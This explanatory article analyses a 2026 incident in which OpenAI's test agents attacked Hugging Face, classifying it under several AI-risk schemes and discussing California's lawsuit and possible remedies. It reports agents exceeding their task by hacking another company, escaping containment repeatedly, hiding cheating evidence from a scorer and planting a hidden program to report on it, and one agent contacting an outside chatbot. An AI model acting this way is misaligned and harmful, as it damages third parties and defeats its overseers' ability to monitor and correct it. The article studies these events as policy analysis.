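Later classifications of AI risk separate some of the questions that the 2008 division joins. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed four categories in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025):

- In **misuse**, a user gets an AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- In **misalignment**, an AI causes harm knowing that its developer did not intend it.
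- In a **mistake**, an AI causes harm without knowing that it is doing so.
- **Structural risks** come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where a change to any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI risks into three categories. Malicious use covers deliberate harm by people. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control over AI. Systemic risks are wider effects on society, such as on employment.

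*The AI risk repository*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, labels each risk separately by entity, intent and timing. It counts a harm as intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is an unexpected result. The two kinds were about equally common in the first edition.

| Scheme | Place of the Hugging Face attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) | Unintended consequences | No person wanted the attack. It would move to hostile acts if an AI's own aims counted. |
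| Google DeepMind (2025) | Misalignment | The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction, through loss of control | No malicious person directed the agents, and OpenAI did not know what they were doing. |
| *The AI risk repository* | AI; intentional; before deployment | The agents acted, the break-in was what they expected to achieve, and it happened during testing. |

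OpenAI would presumably accept the second row. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The category fits only because METR's evidence about what the agents wrote indicates that they knew they were hacking. If they had not known, as Fortune first reported, the same break-in would have been a mistake.

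There is also a case for calling the attack structural, because no single agent was indispensable. If the agent that started the main message board had never run, others might well have used a different board that agents had set up about five hours earlier. This resembles the test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed for structural risks. But the agents were copies of two models, mostly of one, rather than independent parties with separate interests, as rival companies are. OpenAI could therefore have changed the behaviour of nearly all of them by training that one model differently.

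The word "malfunction" is less satisfactory because it suggests a machine that has stopped working. These agents were extremely good at something OpenAI had not asked for, discovering unknown weaknesses in other people's software and organising hundreds of helpers. The *International AI Safety Report* presumably uses the word because a system out of its developer's control has failed to do what the developer wanted, which is also how an accident is usually defined. But a reader who saw only that word would not learn that the system had been pursuing a goal.

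The timing is the doubtful entry in the repository's scheme, because the research model was never meant for release but customers already had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a group of American attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described the company as having "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had not released that model, though the distinction probably made little difference to Hugging Face, since the agents were on its servers either way.

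The first row of the table classifies the attack as unintended and the last as intentional because the 2008 editors were thinking of human intentions, while the repository's compilers allowed for an AI's. The two rows don't disagree about any fact. Counts of the risks each scheme treats as intentional therefore measure different things.

### Who is liable

California's case is the first serious attempt to settle who is responsible for the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the state, which filed the case on 16 November 2026, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly because the company allegedly misled the public about how safely it tests its models. The state also argues that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people.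 It wants a court to change how OpenAI works, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation. No court has yet ruled on the case.

The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known faults. The state does not have to show that OpenAI wanted the attack or that the agents had minds. In its technical report, OpenAI instead attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in.

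The warnings in May and June support California on this point, at least for escapes from the test environment. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen 700 agents organising an attack on another company. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, of which it had made 27 public. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. But if the number is right, losing control was not rare, even if consequences like those in July were.

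An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That may well be true, but it does little to show that the problem was unforeseeable, because each company can be expected to plan for a danger the whole industry knows about.

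The label could matter more in a criminal case. In hacking cases, American prosecutors generally have to show that a person intentionally gained access without permission. They could try to show this about the spies of 2025, but nothing in either August report suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, and an agent cannot stand trial. If the law treated the attack as the agents' own hostile act, nobody could be punished for the offence.

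### Training, security or deterrence

Agents need to handle impossible tasks without breaking into other companies, because they will also meet such tasks in real work. People who regard the attack as an accident will want to repair the test, starting by removing the impossible tasks, which led most of the agents to look for help. OpenAI says it tries to correct faulty exercises but cannot guarantee that every one is solvable when it trains models on such a large scale.

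Better training would deal with the cause that OpenAI identified. The company plans to stop rewarding this kind of behaviour and to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely. It admits that the behaviour is hard to separate from the clever short cuts it often wants agents to find. Persistence poses a similar problem, because it is valuable in long, difficult projects but also made agents in OpenAI's tests more likely to end up on the message board.

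Security measures work even if nobody knows why an agent is trying to escape. They apply equally to a spy, a faulty program and a model trained to get a better score. OpenAI now assumes that its agents may find unknown weaknesses and wants several independent barriers between them and the internet. On 20 September, after the first improvements, another agent got out during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anybody stopped it.

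Deterrence is the usual answer to hostile people, and the attack was an unplanned test of it on AI. The agents expected a scorer to disqualify them if it found that they had cheated. That expectation led them to hide the evidence from the scorer rather than act honestly, and it was the main reason most of them went to Hugging Face.

The agents did respond to risk, though. One prepared a hidden program that would have reported on the scorer after the agent handed in its work. It then estimated that a related trick had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its result and would bring little benefit, and it deleted the program minutes before finishing. Penalties might therefore influence an agent that thought detection was likely and could not interfere with the evidence, but these agents had spent days learning how to interfere with it.

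Developers are easier to deter because they have money and reputations to lose. Lawsuits such as California's could make a company stop a test at the first warning instead of the fourth, but they could also make it more secretive. Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from records OpenAI chose to show METR and a report it chose to publish, and California has now used OpenAI's admissions against it in court.
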